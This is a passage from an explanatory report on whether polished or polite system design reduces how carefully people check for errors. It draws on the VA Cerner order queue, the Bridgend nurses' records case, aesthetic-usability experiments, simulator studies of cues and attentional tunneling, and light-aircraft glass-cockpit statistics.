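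VA's leaders disputed parts of this account. The Deputy Secretary argued that orders went unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistyped data, and that the radiology orders should not have been counted as unfilled. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that the system had offered the wrong destinations and accepted them, and that staff had to deal with every radiology order in the queue. It also found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the launch, although customers had discussed it on a Cerner help forum since 2014. According to a document Cerner produced, a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied knowing about it.

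Cerner and VA's modernisation office called the queue a function, not a coding error. The VA Office of Inspector General agreed that the software was working as designed but concluded that the design had harmed patients. A test of whether the code followed its specification could therefore have missed this design defect.

The report calls the queue "undetectable", but the VA Office of Inspector General (2022) told Congress later that month that it was "not clearly visible to providers". The milder wording is more accurate, because radiology staff with a certain level of access could find their unprocessed orders in a "virtual room". Most hospital staff had to wait for Cerner to send them a daily list.

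Repairs took more than a year. Cerner removed the unmatched destinations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022, and VA staff could generate their own list of stranded orders from March. In June 2022, the head of the modernisation office told inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centres. In July 2022 they still considered both of their recommendations open. These figures are from mid-2022 and do not show how the system performs in 2026.

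### The Bridgend blood-glucose records

In Wales, a defective record misled police and prosecutors. Concerns about patient records at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend arose in early 2013. The inquiry had at one point led to 13 suspensions there and one at another hospital, according to BBC News' *Another Princess of Wales Hospital nurse suspended in records inquiry*. Prosecutors accused nurses of inventing blood-glucose readings for tests they had never done.

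The hospital's meters sent their readings to a central database, which the prosecution relied on. Police suspected nurses of inventing the readings they had recorded that were missing from the database. The computer science magazine cs4fn gives a different explanation. When a reading had an invalid patient number, the system silently put it in a separate bin. Staff were supposed to be able to assign such readings to patients by hand, but nobody had set up a way to do it. When the hospital asked the manufacturer to prepare the data for the police, an engineer "tidied up" the database by deleting the incomplete entries, including all the readings that the nurses had supposedly invented.

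The police did not know about the deletions, and the remaining data showed no obvious sign of them. The defence found the problem by looking at the pattern of the logs. Some days had hardly any readings, and one of the gaps fell on a day when the manufacturer said it had visited the hospital, so the defence asked what the visitors had done.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes lose data and mangle things* reports that, after two weeks of cross-examination before the trial, the judge excluded the computer evidence because it was unreliable and would mislead the jury. The prosecution had no other evidence to submit, so he directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty.

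The ruling settled whether the data were fit to use as evidence, but it did not explain every missing reading. The cs4fn account is a popular retelling, so its technical details deserve less weight than an accident board's findings. The collapse of the case did not clear everyone at the hospital. HuffPost UK's *Bridgend Nurses Jailed After Making Up Blood Sugar Readings For Patients* reports that two other nurses went to prison for faking readings, and that one 82-year-old patient had gone 26 hours without a genuine test. Both nurses and a third had pleaded guilty, according to *Two nurses jailed for neglect after faking patients' blood glucose test results*.

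Investigators seem to have treated the computer's records as more dependable than the nurses', and they would probably have done the same with a plain printout. Nothing suggests that the database persuaded anyone through its attractive appearance. The legal article *Misunderstanding IT* (2018) describes the manufacturer's products as typical in quality and design.

### How far case reports can go

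The Nova Cura best fits the description of a polished interface, because its sharp, zoomable chart made old data look exact. The Royal Majesty is a mixed case, since it had both a convincing map and a silent failure. The other two cases involved only silent failures. The VA system misled clinicians by accepting their orders, and missing entries in the Welsh database misled police.

These cases don't show how often such errors cause harm, because investigators chose them after something had gone wrong. Ships presumably pass safely through badly surveyed waters every day, but accident boards don't report on those voyages. The Royal Majesty's officers had caught bad GPS data several times before, and these successes are on record only because the ship later ran aground. The review of the VA queue is better in this respect because it also counted assessments that found no harm. But the 11,000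 lost orders don't give a failure rate without the total number that clinicians placed.

Hindsight also makes the second officer's response to the red lights and the white water hard to excuse, because the reader knows that the Royal Majesty was 17 miles off course. He encountered these signs one at a time over about two hours, while every instrument he consulted was consistent with his plan. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond when fishermen radioed that evening to tell a cruise ship that it was in an unusual place. The calls were not urgent, they came amid conversation in Portuguese, and they gave a position far from where he believed he was. But the Board thought the lights and the missing buoy should have made him check his position at once.

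The reports also lack a plain-looking system to compare with the polished one. The nearest candidates all differ in more than appearance. The British chart had better data about the reef, and VA's old record system had an error message that the new one lacked. The Greek paper chart is the closest match because it had the same error as the electronic chart in an older format, but nobody was using it to navigate the Nova Cura that morning.

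## Experiments on whether good looks raise judged quality

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can build a plain and a polished version of the same product and see whether people judge them differently. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried this with cash machines, phones, online shops and other everyday products. They have mostly asked how easy a product is to use. Fewer have asked whether people trust it, and fewer still have counted the errors people catch.

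### Cash machines in Japan and Israel

Interest in the aesthetic-usability effect began with a study at Hitachi's design centre in Tokyo. Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, asked 26 people, mostly designers and engineers, to arrange the same keys and displays on a cash machine screen. They had 252 students rate each of the 26 layouts from one to ten for how easy it looked to use and for how beautiful it was. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.589, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

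Kurosu and Kashimura also interviewed interface designers about what makes such a screen efficient and safe. They turned the answers into seven measurements of each layout, which they called its "inherent usability", and compared each with how easy the layout looked:

| Feature of the layout | Association with how easy it looked |
|---|---|
| Beauty, as the students rated it | 0.589 |
| Pattern of the number keys (telephone, calculator or a single row) | 0.730 |
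| Distance of the Yen key from the lower right corner | −0.306 |
| Distance of the cancel key from the number keys | 0.137 |
| Distance of the number keys from the right edge | −0.127 |
| Order of the keys for thousands and ten-thousands | 0.113 |
| Number of key groups | 0.075 |
| Distance of the main display from the upper left corner | 0.000 |

The negative figures mean that layouts with a shorter distance looked easier to use, as the designers would have wanted, but most of the associations were close to zero. Kurosu and Kashimura concluded that beauty may strongly affect users even when they are trying to judge how well an interface works.

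Nobody in the study used a cash machine, although the design website Laws of UX describes it as a comparison with "actual ease of use". The seven measurements were based on designers' rules of thumb, some of which may have been wrong. The study therefore shows that the students' impressions were more closely related to beauty than to most of the rules. It doesn't show that the beautiful layouts were hard to use.

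The pattern of the number keys has a higher figure than beauty, which makes it seem an exception, but the figure is a different statistic, used for categories, that shows only the strength of a relationship and not its direction. Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, looked at the direction and found that the Japanese students had favoured a single horizontal row. Hitachi's designers had advised against that arrangement because it made hand movements inefficient. If the designers were right, the students were badly mistaken about the feature that affected their ratings most.

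Tractinsky repeated the study in Israel, where he expected people to care less about looks, but the correlation between rated beauty and rated ease of use among 104 engineering students was 0.921. He suspected that rating both qualities together had encouraged similar answers, so he had 81 other students rate them in separate rounds. A further 108 rated the layouts alone at a computer, in random order. The results were similar each time, so the method of rating can't explain the whole relationship.

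The high Israeli figure still needs some caution. It compares the average scores of 26 layouts, and averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals. The Israeli students' beauty scores also varied much more (from 3.5 to 8.5, against 5.2 to 6.8 in Japan). A wider spread usually produces a higher correlation, so the Israelis were not necessarily more impressed by beauty than the Japanese.

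### What happened when people used the machine

*What is beautiful is usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000) tested whether first impressions last once people use a machine. Engineering students rated nine of the layouts, then carried out 11 tasks on one of them, such as withdrawing cash or checking a balance. Some students used a layout they had rated as beautiful, and others used one they had rated as middling or ugly. For about half of each group, the program made the machine harder to use by adding delays averaging nine seconds per task, ignoring the first press of some buttons, and removing a shortcut from one task.

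The average task took 37.5 seconds on the machine with these faults and 23.5 seconds on the good one, but the faults had no statistically detectable effect on the students' usability ratings. Beauty did affect those ratings. The correlation between ratings of beauty and usability was 0.66 before use and 0.71 after. Students finished their tasks equally quickly on beautiful and ugly layouts, so speed does not explain the effect of beauty.

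Beauty probably had more chance to influence judgments in this experiment than it would in ordinary life. Tractinsky and colleagues gave participants layouts from the extremes of their own taste, and excluded eight of the 132 participants, who had seen little difference between the most and least beautiful layouts. The students also tended to expect the layouts they found beautiful to be easy to use. Tractinsky and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but this is less reliable than varying beauty and expected ease separately.

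The result is still striking, because users could notice faults of this kind. The students might have noticed the delays and decided that they didn't matter, or expected any bank's computer to be slow. Nobody asked them to list what was wrong, and a tester who timed the responses would have found these faults easily. Laws of UX says that a pleasing design can "mask usability problems" and keep testers from discovering them. This experiment supports the narrower claim that people's overall ratings of a pleasing design may not reveal its problems.

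### Halo, fluency and clarity

The best-known explanation is the *halo effect*, in which one good trait affects how people judge the others. People see beauty at once, so it can influence how they judge everything they learn later. Tractinsky and colleagues borrowed the idea from research showing that people tend to assume a good-looking stranger has a desirable personality. They also suggested that users might have learned to associate good design in one respect with good design in others, or that beauty might improve users' mood and make them judge more generously.

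The halo effect does not extend to every quality. According to a review cited by Tractinsky and colleagues, people strongly associate good looks with social skill, less strongly with intellectual ability, and not at all with integrity. In the Tractinsky team's own experiment, students who found a layout beautiful did not think it contained more information. A user might therefore find a beautiful dosing screen easy to use without believing that its doses are more accurate, though the cash-machine studies did not ask about accuracy.

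*Processing fluency* is the ease with which the mind takes something in. *Visual Aesthetics and Performance* (Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory that people like the look of things they can process fluently. In a broader version, statements that are easy to take in also feel truer, so fluency would matter for text as well as screens. Thielsch and colleagues call the evidence for interfaces mixed.

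Schrepp, Otten and colleagues (2020), in *What Causes the Dependency between Perceived Aesthetics and Perceived Usability?*, propose visual clarity as an explanation. A tidy layout could plausibly look good and also make the right button easier to find. In that case, people who judged the better-looking layout easier to use would often be correct. The halo effect, by contrast, could raise people's opinion of a product whose only merit was its looks.

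Hassenzahl and Monk argued that researchers had overstated the direct link between beauty and usability. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty* (2010), they suggest that people who know little about a product infer from its beauty that it is good, and from its being good that it must be easy to use. When they tested this by controlling for people's overall opinion of each product, beauty and judged usability were no longer related.

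van Schaik, Hassenzahl and Ling (2012), in *User-Experience from an Inference Perspective*, supported a similar model in three studies of websites, and it held up after people had used the sites. If the model is right, beauty has no special power over judgments of usability. A famous brand or a colleague's recommendation might have the same effect, since either could raise someone's overall opinion. These analyses rest largely on relationships between ratings, though, which makes it hard to be sure which judgment came first.

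### When experience outweighs looks

Later experimenters varied beauty and usability separately, and some of their results contradict the cash-machine study. In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) built four versions of an online shop, combining high or low beauty with high or low usability. Eighty people each searched one version for particular items, and rated it before and after. The shop's looks did not affect how usable people thought it was, but the less usable versions frustrated people, who then rated them less beautiful.

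*Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* used a health-care website, which is closer to safety-critical work. The experimenters made four versions of a portal where patients of an imaginary medical practice could do routine tasks, and had people use it on four occasions. The portal's looks did not measurably affect usability ratings, although the experimenters had expected them to sway ratings at first and matter less as people gained experience. The ratings depended on the portal's actual usability and on the occasion, perhaps because people noticed they were getting better at the tasks.

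Other experiments support the original effect. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) gave each adolescent one of two mobile phones that worked identically but looked different. Those with the attractive phone rated it as more usable and finished their tasks faster.

The strength of the faults may explain part of the disagreement. Tuch and colleagues describe their manipulation of usability as strong and say the reversal appeared under those conditions. Someone who can't find a shirt in an online shop has good reason to call the shop hard to use, however good it looks. Looks can count for more when people judge a phone that works well, because they have less evidence about its usability. This fits Hassenzahl and Monk's account, in which people infer what they don't know from what they can see.

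The first step of the claim, that polish raises judged quality, therefore has real but uneven support. Attractive products often get better ratings for ease of use, especially from people who know little else about them, but a bad enough experience can cancel the advantage. That offers little reassurance when the defect is hidden. The shoppers corrected their impression because the shop frustrated them, whereas a silent failure, such as an order that the system accepts but never delivers, frustrates nobody at the time. Users would then have little more than the system's looks to judge it by.

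### Good-looking charts and trust

Two studies from 2025 examined trust in charts, which is closer to whether people believe what a screen shows. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025), people rated graphs as more trustworthy when they found them more attractive. Beauty alone accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. People also trusted a graph more if they thought its maker was skilled with data, shared their values, or wanted to inform rather than persuade.

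Beauty affected trust less when people thought that a graph's maker wanted to inform them. A nurse or ship's officer presumably doesn't suspect that a monitor was designed to persuade anyone, so beauty might affect trust less in safety-critical displays at work than in graphs that people see online. But people in the study rated graphs, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds on a hospital ward or a ship's bridge.

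In the interview study *Trustworthy by Design* (2025), participants tended to trust charts that they found clear and easy to understand, and eleven mentioned visual appeal as a reason for trusting a chart. Many also looked for a source, and an unfamiliar or seemingly biased one could lower their trust. These answers fit the idea of fluency, that people trust information more when it is easy to process, though people are not always good at explaining what has influenced them. Participants who liked a chart's appearance could still object to the source of its data, which suggests that an attractive chart does not stop people from scrutinizing it in other ways. But the study does not establish whether people checked attractive charts less carefully.

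### Do attractive interfaces improve performance?

On average, people do slightly better work on attractive systems, though one might expect worse work if good looks made them careless. Thielsch and colleagues pooled the results of 25 studies with 3,025 participants in a *meta-analysis* and found a small benefit of 0.12 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average user of an attractive system would do better than about 55% of the people using an unattractive one. The results differed a good deal from study to study, and neither the type of product nor the type of task explained why.

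A newer meta-analysis found a larger benefit. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026), Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch pooled 31 studies with 18,794 participants and found a small to medium improvement in performance, with no evidence that attractive design generally makes performance worse. They sensibly included only studies in which users had noticed the difference in attractiveness, which may partly explain the larger result. Individual studies still disagreed. For example, *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance* (Thielsch, Haines and Flacke, 2019) found that a website's looks had no significant effect on speed or accuracy in any of three tasks.

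These results count against making safety-critical systems ugly to keep people alert. But they provide little evidence about how people handle hidden defects, because the studies mostly measured how well people completed tasks on systems that gave right answers. When a system gives a wrong answer, speed can be a misleading measure of performance. A clerk who accepts an incorrect total at a glance finishes sooner than one who adds up the figures again, so a study that measured only time would score the first clerk higher.

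The theories behind this research also disagree about what beauty does to checking. Thielsch and colleagues describe three that bear on it:

- The psychologist and design writer Donald Norman proposed that attractive design puts people in a good mood, which helps them think but may also lead them to overlook flaws in the design.
- Szabo and Kanuka argued that people who see a good design expect better content, and so pay more attention to it.
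- Sonderegger and his co-workers suggested that people spend longer with attractive products because they enjoy using them.

Norman's account predicts that users of a polished system would miss more of its flaws. Under the other two accounts, users might look harder or longer and so find more. Thielsch and colleagues note that systematic tests of such theories are mostly lacking, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger when a polished screen shows a wrong number.

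### Looking for errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are useful for studying how well people find errors, because a wrong formula produces a number that looks like any other. Experimenters can plant errors in a sheet and directly measure the share that people find.

Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and asked 113 business students to find them. Some students saw the sheet on a screen and others on paper, with or without its formulas. Another group got a printout with each formula in small type beneath its result. Overall, the students found only about half of the errors. People using a spreadsheet for ordinary work, who aren't looking for errors, would probably find fewer.

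Presentation made some difference to how many errors students found. With the same errors to find, students with paper copies found more than those at a screen, but they also took longer. The paper may have helped them see the errors or made them work more slowly and carefully.

Seeing the formulas did not help people find more errors, which is surprising because spreadsheet mistakes are often in the formulas. The special printout didn't help them find more either, although it seemed to reduce the number of correct entries they marked as errors. Designers therefore can't assume that showing users how a system reached its answer will be enough for them to catch its mistakes.

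*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reported a somewhat higher catch rate with a more careful procedure. Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet, again with eight planted errors, and tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in groups of three and found 83%, which still left more than one error in the average sheet. The groups only combined the errors their members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

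The students who worked alone were also overconfident about their inspections. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reports the same overconfidence among 35 students who worked alone on a spreadsheet forecasting two years of income for a company selling microwave cookers. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made at least one.

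Panko's explanation is close to the second step of the claim, that people check less when they judge the quality to be higher. People have to decide when to stop looking for errors, and those who are too sure of their work may stop too soon. Experience can make this worse, because someone who skips a thorough check finishes earlier and usually suffers no immediate harm, so skipping it seems like a good decision. Finding a few errors can also increase confidence, because people may take it as proof that they are good at finding them.

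Panko also tested whether it would help to warn some students, before they began, what percentage of earlier students had got the same task wrong. He describes the warning as modestly successful, which offers some support for the idea that people work more accurately when they are less sure of themselves. But the warning changed what the students knew about the task's difficulty and left the look of the spreadsheets unchanged. The students were also overconfident about spreadsheets they had built themselves, and someone who receives a finished product from a manufacturer may trust it for quite different reasons.

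Evidence that polish itself reduces checking is thin. Tractinsky, Tuch and the other experimenters who varied beauty did not plant wrong answers for people to catch. Galletta and Panko planted errors but did not compare an attractive spreadsheet with an unattractive one. A direct test would put the same errors in an attractive interface and a plain one, give people an ordinary task, and record what they checked and what they missed. Asking them to look for errors would spoil the test, because it would make them suspicious when the polished interface might otherwise have made them less so.

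## Experiments with operators on realistic displays, strong cues and polite automation

Researchers working with pilots, soldiers and naval crews have come closer to that direct test. Some gave people wrong cues or staged unexpected events, then counted what people noticed. But they seldom changed only the look of a display. More realistic scenery, a stronger cue or a politer message usually also changed what people could see or how hard they had to work.

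### Faith in realistic displays

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) report that their studies of displays for the US Navy repeatedly found that users preferred displays that looked like the real scene and expected to do better with them, but then did worse. They call this *naive realism*, a misplaced faith in people's ability to get information from realistic displays.

One set of tests compared miniature 3-D models with the usual flat military symbols for marking ships and aircraft on a tactical screen. Navy users were enthusiastic about the models and expected them to be more helpful, but they identified the symbols better when they had to name, memorise and search for the objects.

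Realistic models of aircraft look much alike because real aircraft do, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart. A realistic model also has to show several things through one shape. In one example, two aircraft had identical course lines, but one was flying level to the southeast and the other was descending to the east. The viewer had to tell them apart by the angle of a tiny model plane.

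Perspective also misleads people about distance. An object twice as far away looks half as wide, but a stretch of ground looks only about a quarter as deep. People tend to assume depth shrinks at the same rate as width, so they underestimate distances, especially at the back of a scene. Smallman and two colleagues found this mistake in 71% of the line drawings they collected from psychology students. The error is too small to notice within arm's reach, which may be why people seldom learn to distrust their judgment of distance.

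The Navy work on changes over time is closer to the question of missed errors. Smallman and St. John found that people watching a busy screen could be little better than chance at noticing some changes, and that they overrated their own ability to do so. The researchers then tried two remedies:

- A plain table that listed important changes as they happened cut response times by as much as 80%, and people no longer missed any changes. Users had underestimated how much it would help.
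- An instant-replay tool showed recent events again at high speed. Many participants and other specialists expected it to be useful, but people did worse with it than with no tool at all, because they missed new changes while they watched old ones.

The replay result shows that people can choose a tool that makes them miss more changes. It is weaker evidence against realism itself, because the table found the changes for users, who had to find them on their own in the replay. Someone who relied on the table would presumably have missed any change it left out, but Smallman and St. John do not report testing this.

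In a follow-up study, *Naïve Realism* (2011), people laid out and judged a concealed route across realistic terrain. They generally expected to do better with more realism than they needed. A less detailed picture helped them see the overall shape of the land, which they needed to hide the route. People with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, but those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback on how they had done.

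Realism and beauty are different kinds of polish, so these findings need not conflict with the small benefit of attractive design that Thielsch and colleagues found. An attractive website can contain the same information as a plain one, but a realistic picture adds detail that may hide what the user is looking for. Smallman and St. John do not recommend ugly displays. Users liked their simplified icons, which kept some resemblance to the real object, and identified them well.

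### Realistic scenery and unreliable cues

If people trust realistic pictures too much, they might also trust advice displayed on them too much. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested this with 16 military personnel. The participants searched for targets camouflaged in computer-generated terrain, shown at two levels of detail. The display added cues for some targets, and these were right either every time or 75% of the time. Half the participants steered through the terrain, and the other half watched a route that someone else had steered.

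The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable, apparently because the occasional failures kept them looking around.

Realism had a narrower effect. Yeh and Wickens reported in their fuller 2001 account that more realistic scenery made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. Following a cue that is always right leads to no errors, so this is not overreliance. Realism also had no direct influence on trust in the display, according to the conference paper.

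Yeh (2000), in the doctoral dissertation on this research, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scenery. A person who can't make out a camouflaged vehicle has good reason to rely on an accurate cue. The experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that a realistic picture makes people gullible, though with only 16 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

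### When a strong cue is wrong

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, looked at what happens when a very helpful cue fails. They built 48 objects from coloured toy blocks and placed them around a room. Students wore a headset that laid computer graphics over their view of the room. They studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then had to find that object among the others. They searched without help or with one of three cues:

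- an arrow that always pointed toward the object, however the wearer turned;
- a small map with the object's position marked;
- a picture of the object that stayed in view.

Warden and colleagues analysed the results of 56 students. The cues were always right for half of them, but for the other half they were wrong in 17% of trials, leading them to an object that closely resembled the target but differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The experimenters warned these students in capital letters that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, and let them answer that the target was absent.

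The arrow was the best cue when it was right. It saved about ten seconds per search, and students chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the picture and about 65% without any cue. When the cues were wrong, students answered correctly in only 13% of trials with the arrow and 43% with the picture, so in this report's terms the picture had about three times the arrow's catch rate. (One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the picture, but that appears to be the share of wrong answers.)

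Students who rejected a wrong arrow spent an average of 41 seconds on the trial, compared with 11 seconds for those who accepted it. The students got no feedback on their answers, so someone who kept accepting wrong arrows would have had no reason to slow down.

The arrow still did slightly better overall. If one cue in six is wrong, these figures give about 76% correct answers with the arrow and 74% with the picture. The two would produce equally many correct answers if about 23% of cues were wrong, assuming people behaved the same way at every error rate. Below that rate the arrow gives more correct answers, although a designer might still prefer the picture if following a wrong cue meant firing on the wrong vehicle.

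The picture cue may have protected students mainly by making an object easier to check, since they could look from one to the other. The arrow and the map led students straight to one object, which they then had to compare with their memory of a picture they had seen for five seconds. Warden and colleagues instead argue that students caught few of the arrow's errors because it was realistic and compelling. However, students followed the map almost as readily when it was wrong, even though it was a flat diagram that stayed in one place on the display.

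In the same paper, Warden and colleagues misdescribe an earlier study of realism. They say that Yeh and Wickens (2001) compared an arrow in a headset with a cue on a handheld display, and that the arrow did more harm when it was wrong. But that study compared two levels of realism in the scenery. The description is closer to Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001), *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, which compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one. A reader who used the citation to learn how realism affects trust would get the wrong idea.

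### Attentional tunneling

*Attentional tunneling* occurs when a display or task holds a person's attention so strongly that they miss other important events. For example, Yeh and Wickens's participants overlooked unexpected targets. Much of the concern about tunneling comes from aviation, where new cockpit displays can closely resemble the view from the window.

A *synthetic-vision display* draws the terrain ahead as the pilot would see it in clear weather. Many versions add a "highway in the sky", a row of boxes along the planned route. Flying through the boxes makes it much easier to stay on course. But the display may not show an aircraft that has strayed onto the runway, so a pilot who doesn't also look out the window can miss it.

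Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 studies in which experimenters staged an unexpected event in a realistic flight simulator, such as a radio tower in the aircraft's path. Pilots missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window when they flew with a highway-in-the-sky display, and 33% when they flew without one. In an earlier analysis, Wickens and Alexander also found that pilots missed more events when compelling 3-D cockpit displays attracted their attention.

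Wickens and colleagues combined results from studies that used different events, pilots and simulators, so the displays may not account for the whole gap. Their comparison is also between flying with and without the highway, so it does not show whether a plainer drawing of the same highway would have held attention any less.

Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, made a more controlled comparison and got the opposite result. They had 40 pilots fly three landing approaches in a simulator. All saw the same synthetic terrain, but half followed a tunnel and half followed written commands for heading and altitude. On the last approach, a storm shown on a small map in the corner of the display changed direction. Afterwards, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 20% of the others.

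This is probably because the tunnel made flying easier. Pilots who used it strayed from the route by 15 metres on average, compared with 203 metres for those with written commands, who presumably had little attention to spare for the weather. Iani and Wickens suggest that their result differed from earlier ones because watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, so a change was not a complete surprise, and because the change appeared inside the cockpit rather than outside the window.

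Together, the studies suggest that an easy-to-use display frees attention for things the user already knows to watch, but may leave them more exposed to unexpected events that the display doesn't show. For example, a nurse who knows that a pump's battery often fails may watch it better if the rest of the pump is easy to use, but that ease might not help her notice a hidden defect of a kind she has never heard of.

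Tunneling can also occur without a realistic display. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists other causes, including dealing with a fault, complacency about automation, and head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's view through the windscreen. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one.

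Automation that behaves badly can have the same effect. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, by Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, describes simulator experiments in which operators came into conflict with an automated system and became so absorbed in resolving the conflict that they neglected visual and even audible alarms. They missed the alarms because something had visibly gone wrong, not because an attractive screen had reassured them.

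### Polite and rude automation

A system's manner is another surface quality that might affect trust. In 2004, the automation researchers Parasuraman and Miller asked whether a computer's *etiquette* matters even if it has no face, voice or personality. By etiquette they meant the behaviour people expect from a considerate colleague, such as not interrupting.

They tested 16 people, some of them pilots, on a flight simulation. The participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated aid watched the engines and advised them what to check when it suspected a fault. The experiment varied two things:

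- **Etiquette.** The polite aid gave a five-second warning before it offered advice, stayed quiet if the person was already making the check, and waited for them to finish one step before it suggested the next. The rude aid interrupted without warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged them on to the next step too soon.
- **Reliability.** The aid gave correct advice on either six or eight out of ten engine faults.

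People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was polite. They did almost as well with the polite but less reliable aid as with the rude but more reliable one. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern.

This result is worrying for trust calibration because politeness raised people's trust in an aid that was wrong 40% of the time. But their diagnoses also improved, so the extra trust did not do more harm than good in this task. Parasuraman and Miller reported the overall share of correct diagnoses in each condition, which isn't enough to tell whether people accepted more wrong advice from the polite aid but more than made up for it elsewhere because they weren't interrupted.

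The polite aid was also easier to work with because it left people alone while they were thinking, which could have improved their diagnoses without any change in trust. To test whether interruption alone explained the result, Parasuraman and Miller ran another group in which the aid interrupted with general reminders instead of specific instructions. These interruptions made no significant difference to diagnoses or trust, but the group had only four members, too few to rule out even a fairly large effect.

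The results of a 2024 Clemson University study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, agree only in part. The researchers again compared good and bad etiquette, with automation that was 60% or 80% reliable. They also compared automation that only analysed information with a more advanced kind that recommended a decision. Bad etiquette made people rely on the automation more and increased automation bias. With the more advanced automation at 80% reliability, it also improved their performance. But it increased their workload and lowered their confidence in themselves.

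The effect on performance therefore ran in opposite directions in the two experiments, at least with the most capable automation. One plausible reason is that a pushy system wears people down until they follow its advice. That helps when the advice is usually right and people would often have been wrong alone. It would presumably worsen performance in a task where people were better than the automation.

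Other Clemson results, from 2021, suggest that people do not always rely most on the automation they trust most. People trusted the polite automation more on some measures, as Parasuraman and Miller had found, but bad etiquette produced better performance in certain conditions. Under Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, a person may follow a nagging machine without trusting it. A designer who measured only trust would conclude that politeness was the greater danger, but the 2024 results on automation bias suggest that rudeness was.

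Neither experiment supports designing safety-critical systems to hold back warnings. In Parasuraman and Miller's view, good etiquette includes interrupting when there is something important to say. They count the Royal Majesty's faint warning as a breach of etiquette, since a human navigator who had lost the satellite signal would have been expected to tell the captain clearly. They also point to early collision-warning systems in airliners, which sounded so many apparently false alarms that crews began to ignore them.

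### What small simulator studies can show

Small experiments can detect large effects but measure them imprecisely. In Iani and Wickens's study, 12 of 20 pilots with the tunnel noticed the storm, compared with 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 68. The tunnel probably helped in that task, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

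A finding of no difference is even harder to interpret. Yeh and Wickens's experiment, with 16 participants, can't establish that realism never affects trust, and Parasuraman and Miller's, also with 16, can't establish that politeness has as much effect as 20 points of reliability. In Warden's experiment, the arrow's 13% catch rate comes from 28 students who each saw only two wrong arrows. The gap between the arrow and the picture is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages could differ considerably in another group.

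Another difficulty is that an experimenter can truly surprise each person only once. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed 50% of the first unexpected events outside the window but only 23% of later ones. Some of that drop may be due to the displays, since more of the first events came from studies with a highway in the sky. But people who have just seen one failure are probably more alert to the next. An experiment in which every sixth cue is wrong may therefore make users look more careful than they would be with a system that fails once a year.

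Simulators can also exaggerate the danger. Wickens and colleagues had planned to include real accident reports, but found that in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots had eventually noticed the problem. The reports did not make clear how long this took. A simulator study may count a late discovery as a miss, although in a real flight a few more seconds might be enough to recover. The students in Warden's experiment also had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong arrow, while a soldier might take longer over the same choice.

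The studies of cues and tunneling are not fully independent of one another, because Wickens took part in most of them and the later ones tested predictions from the earlier ones. He and his colleagues did publish results that contradicted their expectations, including the finding that the tunnel helped pilots notice the storm. But a team with different tasks and assumptions might not find the same effects. Results can change a lot when another group tries a similar idea, as they did in the two etiquette experiments.

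## Statistics from aircraft, hospitals and AI assistants in use

Statistics from light aircraft, hospitals and an AI assistant cover far more people than the simulator studies and record real consequences, but their results have more possible explanations because buyers and users, rather than experimenters, decide who gets which display. People with the newer system may also do different work, in different conditions, with different training. If such a difference also affects the outcome, it is a *confounder*, and it can make a display look harmful or helpful when the display had no effect.

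### Screens in light aircraft

A *glass cockpit* shows flight information on computer screens instead of dials. One screen typically combines the six basic flight instruments, and another can show maps, weather and terrain. Light aircraft adopted glass cockpits quickly, and 92% of the piston-engined airplanes delivered in 2006 had them, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010).

In *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010), the NTSB compared 8,364 single-engine airplanes built from 2002 to 2006 to test whether new cockpit screens made flying safer, as it had expected.

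| | Glass | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
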